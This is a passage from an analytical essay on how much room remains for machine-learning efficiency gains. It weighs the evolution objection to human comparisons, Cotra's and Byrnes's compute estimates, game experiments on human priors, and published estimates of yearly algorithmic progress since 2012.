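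An unevolved network needed 1,597 epochs to learn to match items to their attributes with the required accuracy, while a network produced by 4,000 generations of selection needed 148. The evolved networks were no better at the task before training, so selection had sped up their learning without giving them the skill in advance. However, the offspring inherited every parameter directly rather than through a small genome, and they learned the same task as their ancestors. The journal *eLife* judged the evidence incomplete. Together, the two studies show that a small genome can encode skill and that selection can speed up learning, but neither shows selection producing a small genome that encodes a faster general learner.

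### A short description can be expensive to find

Each of those 4,000 generations required training a whole population of networks. This training almost certainly took far more computation than the 1,449 epochs it saved a single descendant. Human evolution may likewise have taken far more computation than it saves one person, even if the human genome is small.

A ten-digit safe combination takes only about 33 bits to write down, but finding it by trying combinations one at a time takes about five billion attempts on average. Similarly, a good learning method might fit in a few megabytes and still be extremely hard to discover.

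Cotra estimated that evolution used 10^41 FLOP. She multiplied 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, by 10^25 FLOP per second for the nervous systems of all the animals alive at any one time. Her estimate is 17 orders of magnitude higher than the common estimate for one human lifetime, and it amounts to more than 10^31 operations for every bit in the human genome.

Cotra treats 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop human-level AI. Most of those operations went into animals' daily lives, and only a tiny part of what happened to each animal affected the genes it passed on. Evolution is also a poor search method because it keeps or discards whole organisms, whereas gradient descent (the usual way of training a network) calculates how to change each parameter. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent even in their simulation of evolution because it was more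 efficient. Still, a search that needed only a billionth of Cotra's total would use 10^32 FLOP, or 100 million human lifetimes of computation.

The total could be too low because it counts only nervous systems, and a simulated evolution would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of the figure and works out an alternative from thermodynamics. Cotra's report also underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a better-known fault that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes. That error affects her dates for advanced AI but not her estimate of how much computation evolution used.

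The genome's small size therefore rules out only the version of the evolution objection in which people inherit a store of knowledge comparable to a trained model. Evolution could still have found a short and very good learning method through an enormous search.

### Taking familiar assumptions away

Video games allow a direct test of how much people rely on prior knowledge in a new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same structure and shortest solution, and one further version in which the ladders worked differently. They recruited 120 new players for each version and did not explain the goal to them.

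| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
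| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues removed | 20 or more | 40 |

In the hardest version, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The true average is probably higher still, because so many people gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, on similar changes to a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when similar things stopped looking alike, taking nearly twice as long. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

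Still, prior knowledge of what things look like explains only part of the human advantage. People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when the textures were unfamiliar. The program needed about 4 million in either version, so the new textures narrowed the gap from roughly 1,300x to 600x. If removing every visual cue slowed people elevenfold in the small game, as it did in the large one, they would still need only about a hundredth as many actions as the program. But they would still know how gravity works and what arrow keys do, so a better learning rule may not explain all of the remaining gap.

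The same experiment gives some support to Marblestone's emphasis on rewards. The game rewarded the player only for finishing, and a standard reinforcement learning method came nowhere near finishing in 10 million steps. The program that did finish also had a built-in reward for curiosity.

The players were adults, so the experiment can't separate what they inherited from what they had learned since birth. They must have learned some of it, such as the fact that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point to research on infants, who have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. Removing the assumptions that develop earliest also hurt players most. This is consistent with inheritance, but even a two-month-old may have learned something about objects from seeing them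 since birth.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the reverse experiment by giving human-like assumptions to a machine. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains objects of various kinds, that some pursue goals, and that objects affect one another only through contact. It considers 14 kinds of interaction, such as destroying or collecting something. As it plays, it searches for the rules that best explain the events so far. It deliberately brings together objects that have not yet touched, and uses its current rules to plan ahead.

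Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. Its learning efficiency, a score combining how many levels a player won and how quickly, was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the games. A standard reinforcement learning program was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. When they replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random moves, it failed on many of the games.

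EMPA shows how a few assumptions can greatly reduce the experience needed to learn, because it rules out any world its language can't describe. With ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games, and EMPA assigns them equal probability at the start. Identifying one of them takes only about 125 yes-or-no answers, because 2^125 is about 4 × 10^37. A few hundred moves can supply those answers.

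The result is limited because EMPA's assumptions fit the games almost perfectly. The researchers' games use the same description language that EMPA uses for its guesses. EMPA also receives a list of objects and their positions, so it never has to learn to see. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less well, and where people's own assumptions come from.

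Prior knowledge can be a handicap when it doesn't fit the task. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning one more skill

Patel has another reply to the evolution objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, one that doesn't depend on the genome. If the trillions of tokens used in pretraining (the long first stage of training) only bring a model to where evolution brought people, the model should then learn as efficiently as a person does. But pretrained models still need the hundreds of experts per skill mentioned earlier, which educated adults don't need.

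That comparison leaves out the easiest way to teach a model, which is to put the material in its prompt. Given the documentation for an unfamiliar programming library, or a few examples of a new notation, a current model can often use it at once, without any change to its parameters. This is the closest equivalent to a programmer reading a manual, and it takes about as little data. It also fits the evolution objection well, since a learner that was slow to train from nothing learns quickly once it has the right background.

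A model retains what it learns from a prompt only while the text remains in its context. A programmer who learns a language remembers it, gets better with use, and learns the next one more easily. Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people constantly update their knowledge while they work on a problem, and that later steps depend on those updates. A system that couldn't do this would be like someone with amnesia. He was writing about GPT-3. Newer models can reason through much longer stretches of text, so the contrast is less sharp now, but it still applies to anything that takes a person months of practice.

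Making a new skill permanent requires developers to change the model's parameters, which takes large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already gets right at least occasionally, so experts first have to demonstrate the skill. Patel also points out that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of uses. They therefore have little reason to economise and may buy many more examples than a model needs. Even so, people still seem to have an advantage over models in acquiring lasting skills, and inherited knowledge doesn't obviously explain it. The number of experts that developers hire is a poor measure of the size of that advantage.

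### Whether pretraining corresponds to evolution or to a lifetime

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman proposes a different comparison, in which pretraining corresponds to evolution and learning from a prompt corresponds to human learning. Pretraining and evolution are both slow and resource-intensive, and both compress a vast amount of experience. Both also proceed by small steps, each of which brings a slight, immediate improvement. Learning from a prompt, like a person's learning, happens as the information arrives and takes little energy.

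In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the source code that a developer writes to train a network. Running that code corresponds to lifetime learning, the trained network to an adult, and the developer to evolution. He expects people to keep designing learning methods themselves, because such methods rest on a few simple principles and take a lot of compute to run, so searching through them automatically would take a very large amount. Image classifiers, by contrast, take little compute to run and are far too complicated to write by hand, so developers leave their design to training.

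The meaning of the word counts depends on which analogy we use. If the genome is like source code, a person's 200 million words correspond to a model's trillions of training tokens, and people learn from far less data. If pretraining is like evolution, those 200 million words correspond to the text in a prompt. A model can pick up a new notation from a few hundred tokens, so on this analogy models might need less data than people do.

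The size of the genome supports Byrnes, because a large model's parameters take up thousands of times more space and so can't play quite the same part. Buckman acknowledges this and adds that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. He suggests that developers may be putting more into parameters than biology puts into DNA. One reader of his essay replied that the essential part of a model is probably much smaller than its parameter count suggests, which would make the difference in size matter less.

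Models' ability to learn from prompts supports Buckman's view, because the method they use to do it was produced by training rather than written by an engineer. Byrnes partly concedes the point for GPT-3, but he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for human-level AI. Pretraining gives a model general ways of learning, which people might get from evolution, but it also fills the same parameters with facts about history, medicine and programming, which no one inherits.

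## What the evolution objection shows and which evidence avoids it

The evolution objection is that people learn quickly partly because of what they inherit. If so, their speed is weaker evidence that a machine could learn with less data or compute, but it isn't evidence that a machine couldn't. Similarly, hearing that there is a conference in town removes a reason to think a full restaurant has good food, but it gives no reason to think the food is bad.

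People would seem to learn quickly if brains used a much better learning method, but also if no such method existed and evolution had given them a good start. The more their inheritance explains, the less their speed helps us decide between these possibilities. If it explained everything, the human comparison would tell us nothing, and we should return to our earlier view of machine learning, but not to a more pessimistic one.

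The objection implies a ceiling on machine learning only if evolution would have found any better method and today's machines already match what it found. But evolution could search only among methods that living cells can carry out. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a learning rule built for neurons would probably have no advantage on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. It points out that neurons are noisy, imprecise and poor at communicating over long distances, while GPUs have none of these problems. By the same reasoning, methods that suit chips may never have been available to evolution.

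The post also observes that "evolution" by itself doesn't explain what people inherit or what it does. Whatever they inherit has to fit in the genome and do some specific job, and an engineer who knew the job might be able to build something else that does it.

### A fast learner with an inherited file

A hypothetical program learns new skills with a thousandth of the compute its rivals use. Its owner correctly explains that it starts from a 750-megabyte file, about the size of the human genome, which took a very long time to find. The evolution objection is the same kind of explanation. Whether the rivals can now reduce their own compute use depends on how they can get such a file.

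In an example with invented numbers, a rival that starts from random numbers uses 1,000 units of compute per skill, and one that starts from the file uses 1. The original search for the file took 10 million units. One general pretraining run, which does the same job as the file, takes 50,000.

| How rivals get the file | Average cost per skill over 1,000 skills | Average cost per skill over a million skills |
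|---|---|---|
| They do without it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| They copy it | 1 | 1 |
| They replace it with one pretraining run | 51 | 1.05 |
| They search for it again, once | 10,001 | 11 |
| They search again for every skill | 10,000,001 | 10,000,001 |

If rivals can copy the file, the compute they need falls a thousandfold at once. They don't have to count the 10 million units that went into the search, just as nobody who trains a network today counts the experiments behind the standard optimiser. Biologists can read the human genome, but it works only inside cells, and nobody knows how to run it on a chip. Engineers might still copy parts of it indirectly. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that once researchers understand the brain in broad outline, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them add the details quickly.

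Pretraining takes 50,000 units, but it has saved at least that many by the 51st skill, and over a million skills it is nearly as good as a copy. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes why this was harder for evolution. The animals of one generation perform many billions of steps of learning, but when they die that learning is lost, apart from a slight change in which traits are common. Developers can save a network's parameters and reuse them. However, this reduces the training needed only for later skills. A developer who wants a more capable system than any that exists may have to pretrain a larger network from the beginning, and use the 50,000 units again.

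If rivals have to repeat the search, learning a thousand skills takes ten times the resources it would take without the file. A single search can still be worthwhile, but only after the file has been used to learn about 10,000 skills. If each skill needs its own search, the file never saves enough to make up for the searching.

If engineers can design learning methods themselves, as Byrnes expects in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, they don't need to search as evolution did. The LessWrong post predicts a mixture of design and search. A simple drive such as curiosity may be easy to rediscover, but drives that evolution tuned to particular environments would probably take a lot of compute to recreate.

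The explanation for the program's speed is the same in every row of the table, but the result ranges from a thousandfold saving to a huge loss. We therefore can't use the evolution objection to determine how much machines can improve. Even the worst row shows only that this file takes more work to make than it saves, and another method might not need a file.

### Opposed readings of the human gap

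Byrnes thinks researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His main evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units. He believes it starts out more or less random and uniform, so nearly everything in it comes from learning. He also points out that the human brain evolved only a little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and that people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Evolution can't have prepared people for these in particular. This is a good reply to the idea that people inherit detailed knowledge, but it shows only that human learning is general, and a general method can still need a lot of computation.

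Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take something like one gaming GPU and a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. If we take Chinchilla as typical of that year, this is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The common estimate for a human lifetime, 10^24 FLOP, is about 1,700 times higher. For his guess to be right, either the brain must do much less useful computation than people usually assume, or chips must be able to do the same learning with far fewer operations. He says the guess rests on many opinions about what the brain computes. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC of the time could run a human-level system at human speed, but that estimate didn't cover training.

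A better method may also take a long time to find, though Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of work between its first impressive results and AI far beyond human ability. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that a simple core doesn't imply that people will get the resulting algorithms quickly. Byrnes compares the search to trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics that might have an elegant proof. If he is right about the brain, that supports claims 1 and 2, that some gains remain and that they amount to several orders of magnitude, but not a forecast of steady progress at the recent rate.

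*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* explains most of the gap between people and deep learning without appealing to a major undiscovered algorithm. It argues that people draw on earlier learning, that their brains are large, and that developers have no reason to economise on text. Brains also probably use model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner predicts the results of its actions and practises on imagined sequences of events. This allows many rounds of practice from one real experience, but each round takes computation. The post concludes that most ways of closing the gap would take more total compute than leading systems use now.

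That conclusion depends on undiscovered methods resembling the ones surveyed in the LessWrong post. The LessWrong poster admits in the comments that this may reflect a lack of imagination. The untested training regime in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, for example, would save both data and compute if it worked. According to the post, some improvements do save both, but they should become rarer as developers use up the easy ones. Even if the post is right, the limit applies only to gains from using less data. A developer with ample text could still look for ways to use fewer operations per token.

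In the post's comments, Byrnes disputed parts of it, including its view of whether imagined practice counts as experience. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, trained on 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games important. He argues that a person who replays a memory mostly stops paying attention to their surroundings, so replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

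He also said that the post had misread his example of a teenager learning to drive. He agrees that counting only a few dozen hours of practice leaves out everything else the teenager has learned, but he argues that no general algorithm available today could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger program would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. An experiment could test this forecast. If the program failed, someone could still use evolution to explain the failure, because the experiment would match a person's lifetime of experience but not what they inherit.

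Others infer from the gap that human-level AI is far off. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard (2025) lists data efficiency as one of six such problems and considers human-level AI very unlikely within five to ten years. One of Bouchard's examples is AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned from 971,000 human games and then, by Bouchard's figure, played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The LessWrong post gives a figure of 13,300 years, calculated from the published training details. Either figure is far longer than any professional has played.

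Bouchard's inference depends on two premises. The first is that human-level AI requires human-like data efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes a plan without that requirement. AI companies intend to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the data problem. The second premise is that a solution will take a long time. Bouchard refuses to extrapolate any trend without an explanation of its cause, and calls the estimate of five to ten years a vague intuition.

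Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) tries to put a number on the wait, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. The longer something has lasted so far, according to this rule, the longer it will probably continue. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the usual formula for the chance of waiting more than another t years is:

P(wait longer than t) = T/(T + t)

The transformer, the network design behind current language models, is nine years old. Setting the chance of no breakthrough to one half gives t = T, so the median wait for a breakthrough of the same size is nine more years. Setting it to three quarters gives t = T/3, so there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He concludes that even someone who thinks AI needs another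 breakthrough this large should allow a 25% chance that it comes in the next three to five years.

The formula treats today as a random moment in the wait and uses no information about the research. Its answer also depends on which discoveries count as breakthroughs. Alexander shows that needing a new method doesn't mean human-level AI is far off, but his rule is the kind of unexplained extrapolation that Bouchard rejects.

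### Four tests for direct evidence

Direct evidence about the future efficiency of machine-learning methods comes from observing the methods themselves, without comparing them to humans. It avoids the evolution objection because an experimenter can control what each machine starts with. Two networks can begin from the same random numbers or the same pretrained parameters, so inheritance can't explain a difference in how they learn. An observation can still be poor evidence for other reasons, which four tests help identify.

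Evidence should measure the quantity in the claim. Epoch AI's estimates of software progress, for example, don't isolate algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes describes another mistake. A developer buys more chips, but delays in moving data between them cut the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. Training the same model still takes the same number of operations, so this isn't a 1.5x algorithmic gain. Anyone who counts it as one and also counts the new chips as growth in compute has counted the same improvement twice.

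A good observation also holds other inputs fixed. If a model has a better design, more data and more compute than its predecessor, its higher score doesn't show how much the design contributed. Byrnes gives a hypothetical case in which a new design is N times as efficient as the old one at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Developers adopt it in 2018 and then increase only the compute. A trend measured against the old design would show an extra tenfold gain by 2025, although nobody had improved the method since 2018. MIT FutureTech's summary of the work by Gundlach and colleagues raises the possibility that growth in compute also drives much of what looks like algorithmic progress in real systems.

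A forecast about the largest models needs tests near their size, or measurements at several smaller sizes that show how the gain changes with scale. Large training runs are expensive, so researchers often compare methods in small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but a gain in a small network may vanish or grow in a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of improvements that grow with scale as weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress.

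Finally, the result should be one that would be unlikely if little room for progress remained. Gains that weaker developers make by copying the leaders fail this test. A comment on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* describes a similar problem with models such as Grok 3, which many people believe reached high ability by using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, the next model to match one of them will seem far more efficient even if the best methods haven't improved. A long record of past gains is also weak evidence, and less informative than a change in their rate, because it would look much the same a year before the gains ran out.

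The comparison with people is weak on all of these except perhaps scale. It mainly measures data rather than compute, it can't hold inheritance fixed, and people could look efficient regardless of how much room machines had to improve.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the strength of two pieces of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

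To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose claim 2, that several orders of magnitude of progress remain, starts with a probability of 50%. Suppose also that the chance of people looking as efficient as they do is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, since evolution might have given them a head start. The human comparison then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the claim's probability to 60%.

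Suppose a well-designed experiment gives a result that had a 0.5 chance if the claim is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. This result multiplies the odds by 5, which by itself would raise the probability from 50% to 83%. Combined with the human comparison, it gives odds of 7.5 to 1, or 88%. The strength of evidence depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the human observation even though its result was less likely whether the claim is true or false.

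The evolution objection affects the 0.6, the chance that people would look efficient even if machines had little room to improve. Someone who had never considered evolution might have put that chance at 0.3, which would make the ratio 3. The objection cuts the ratio to 1.5. If inheritance explained everything, the chance would be 0.9 and the ratio 1, leaving the odds unchanged. The ratio would fall below 1 only if people were more likely to look efficient when machines had little room to improve than when they had a lot, and the objection gives no reason to think so. The experiment, by contrast, could have counted against the claim. A failure would have had a 0.5 chance if the claim is true and a 0.9 chance if it is false, so it would have cut the claim's probability from 50% to about 36%.

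Multiplying 1.5 by 5 assumes that, once we know whether the claim is true, learning about human efficiency wouldn't change the probability of the experiment's result. This is plausible if the experiment compares two optimisers, but less so if it tests a method copied from the brain, since the same feature might explain both people's efficiency and the method's success.

A more common problem is counting a repeated experiment as independent evidence. If a second team reruns the experiment with the same code and data, it will probably get the same result whether or not much room for progress remains. If the chance of that is 0.95 when much room remains and 0.9 when it doesn't, the repeat multiplies the odds that much room remains by only about 1.06. If the first result multiplied those odds by 5, the two results together multiply them by about 5.3, whereas treating them as independent would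 give 25.

### Which claims each kind of evidence can reach

The strength of evidence also depends on which claim it is meant to support. An experiment that multiplies the odds of claim 1 by 5 may hardly change the odds of claim 2.

| Evidence | What researchers compare | Claims it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | The compute that successive models needed for the same ability | Claim 3, that gains continue at the recent rate |
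| Controlled comparisons | Old and new methods, with the same data and compute | Claim 1, that some gains remain, and part of claim 4, that gains continue without growth in compute |
| Fixed-data tests | Different methods on the same limited data | Claim 1, if researchers also count the compute |
| Returns to research | Growth in efficiency and growth in cumulative research effort | Claims 3 and 4 |

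Trends are the most natural evidence for claim 3, but they support it only if the causes of the past rate, including growing budgets, persist. A controlled comparison supports claim 1 when the better method isn't yet part of the most efficient systems. If researchers repeat the comparison at several scales, they can also learn whether the gain depends on growing compute, which is relevant to claim 4.

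Fixed-data tests measure sample efficiency, so they are relevant to claim 1 only when total compute also falls. Returns to research are relevant to claim 3 because they relate the pace of progress to the effort behind it. To test claim 4, researchers have to separate the effect of people's work from the effect of experimental compute, which is difficult when both grew together.

Claim 2 is the hardest to establish directly. An experiment could do so by finding a method a thousand times more efficient than today's best. After a smaller gain, we would still have to guess how many more gains would follow. A series of large gains that showed no sign of shrinking would make the claim more likely, but the claim would still be an extrapolation.

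A slowdown wouldn't necessarily refute claim 2 either. Byrnes describes two views. The first is that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible for a given approach, data and hardware, until someone finds a different approach. The second is that any approach can be improved by orders of magnitude through many changes that take thousands of person-years to discover. He leans towards the first, though he considers the history of language models weak evidence either way. If the first view is right, gains from today's kind of network could nearly stop, making claim 3 false for a time, while another kind of network could still be a thousand times more efficient.

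## Measured rates of efficiency gain since 2012

To judge whether gains will continue at the recent rate (claim 3), we first need to know that rate. Researchers have measured it in two ways. Some match models by ability, looking for successive ones that reach the same level with less and less training compute. Others fit a statistical model that predicts ability from compute and release date, then calculate the yearly gain from the fit. Most of the results measure software progress, which includes gains from better data.

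### Matching models of equal ability

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a simple example in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family came out about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better on standard tests than Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months is equivalent to this yearly saving:

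10^(12/7.5) ≈ 40x

Efficiency gains measured over short intervals can give absurd yearly rates. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 and surpassed the original three months later with a fifth of the compute, which is equivalent to a gain of 625x a year.

A longer comparison is between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. They took about the same training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Converting that difference into a compute saving requires knowing how quickly scores rise with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s points and the newer model is d points ahead, the efficiency gain is 10^(d/s). Epoch AI took the relationship between compute and score from other GPT models and got a gain of 2x to 5x a year, which compounds to between 37x and 4,300x over a little more than five years.

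This calculation could understate or overstate the gain. The other GPT models came out in different years, so better methods account for some of their rising scores. Crediting the whole rise to compute makes compute look more useful than it was and the gain look smaller. But OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b partly on the outputs of a larger model. The comparison leaves out that model's compute, which would make the gain look larger.

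The best-known series of matched models is in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that included the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. GoogLeNet matched it in 2014 with 4.3x less training compute than AlexNet. The reduction reached 11x with MobileNet in April 2017, 21x with ShuffleNet in July 2017 and 44x with EfficientNet in 2019. Required compute therefore halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7x a year. All of these networks were trained on the same images, so this series, unlike most, excludes gains from better data.

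Even here, small choices changed the result. AlexNet got within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30x gain instead of 44x. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate smoothly for the later networks instead of in sudden steps. This often raised the measured gain by 2x to 4x, although it did not meaningfully change the networks' final accuracy. The 44x figure also leaves out the compute that developers used to search for a good design.

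Efficiency improved faster on other tasks, though over shorter periods. OpenAI reported that the transformer surpassed a three-year-old translation system with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 4x a year. AlphaZero matched its year-old predecessor at Go with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI cautioned that it had only a few data points on a few tasks and that the trends might not generalise.

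The measured efficiency gain depends on the chosen level of performance as well as the task. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy standard makes better methods look less important, because early networks could have met it with somewhat more compute. To meet a hard standard, they might have needed an enormous amount. If an old method could never exceed 80% accuracy, however large the network, then the efficiency gain from its successor, measured at 81%, would be infinite.

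### Fitting a curve to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to image classifiers at many performance levels, so they did not have to choose a single standard. They found that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* gives their result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5x, with an 80% interval equivalent to 1.8x to 6x. This rate is considerably faster than the one from the AlexNet series, although both concern image recognition.

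Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in 2024. They started from the scaling law and assumed that every parameter and every token becomes more useful at a steady rate. In their preferred version, the loss of a model released t years after the starting date is:

L = A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b

Here g is the yearly growth in the usefulness of parameters, and h is the same for data. The equation leaves out E, the loss of an ideal predictor, because the data gave a poor estimate of it and including it barely changed the result. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g + h) each year.

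"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses results for 231 models on three standard collections of text, covering 2012 to 2023. It compares about 90 versions of an equation for model performance by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5x to 64x.

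*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that fitting needs a lot of good data, which is seldom available, and assumes one form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right. Compute and date also rise together, so it can be hard to tell from a fit which of them explains the models' improvement.

Extrapolating the fitted rate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no direct observation of a gain even half that large. This is partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with today's compute, so there is no old model of comparable ability. The 22,000x estimate therefore depends on the form of the fitted equation.

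### Recent estimates

Tests of AI models soon become too easy, which makes it hard to measure a long trend. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, and estimates both from 1,324 scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never given the same test.

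To get an efficiency gain from this scale, they used a simple relationship between ability and training compute:

ability = k × log(compute) + q

The slope, k, measures how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The second term, q, measures the quality of the method and rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

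The estimate depends heavily on k. Taking k from the first Llama generation gave 5x a year, from the second 4x, and from Llama 3.1 20x, with intervals that together run from 1x to 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Taking k from all the models at once gave 2.7x, which is probably too low because that slope includes some of the improvement in methods. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20x. Direct matching gave a median of 10x, but individual results ran from 2x to 400x.

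*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of ability, the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Among models with the same training method, a 1% increase in compute raised the time horizon by about 0.45%. At that rate, effective compute must have grown about 14x a year to produce the trend. Training compute grew roughly 4x a year, which leaves a gain of about 3.5x a year to attribute to better methods and data.

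The 0.45% in this estimate comes from only two model families, and the estimate is sensitive to the trend in time horizons. METR's researchers found signs that the doubling time fell to four months in 2024. If it did, and the other two numbers stayed the same, the gain would be about 24x a year.

Scher used direct matching on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of 12 scores on a combined index of ten tests, he fitted a line through the models that each reached that score with less compute than any before it. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line, with a range from 2x to about 30,000x. An average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most came to 57x a year, which his title rounds to 60x. Taking other research into account, Scher put the rate at about 20x a year.

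The estimate in the last row of the table, 10x a year including post-training, is a judgement rather than a calculation. It comes from Epoch AI's newsletter article, whose author also worked on both Ho papers. Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to reason through a problem before answering.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Method | Stage of training | Fall in required compute per year | Interval |
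|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition | Matching | Whole training run | 1.7x | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | Fitting | Whole training run | 2.5x | 1.8x to 6x (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | Fitting | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, recalculated) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 38 tests combined | Fitting | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 1x to 50x (across model families) |
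| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | Fitting | Mostly pretraining | 3.5x | 2x to 37x (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Ten tests combined | Matching, then judgement | Mostly pretraining | 16x to 57x measured, 20x judged | 2x to 200x (80%, judged) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability | Judgement | Pretraining and post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Several estimates are close to 3x a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. Byrnes lists three: the halving time of eight months, a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 3x, which they derived from falling prices. The first concerns pretraining, while the third is based on what customers pay to use models that are already trained, so the two could agree by coincidence.

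### Which way the biases run

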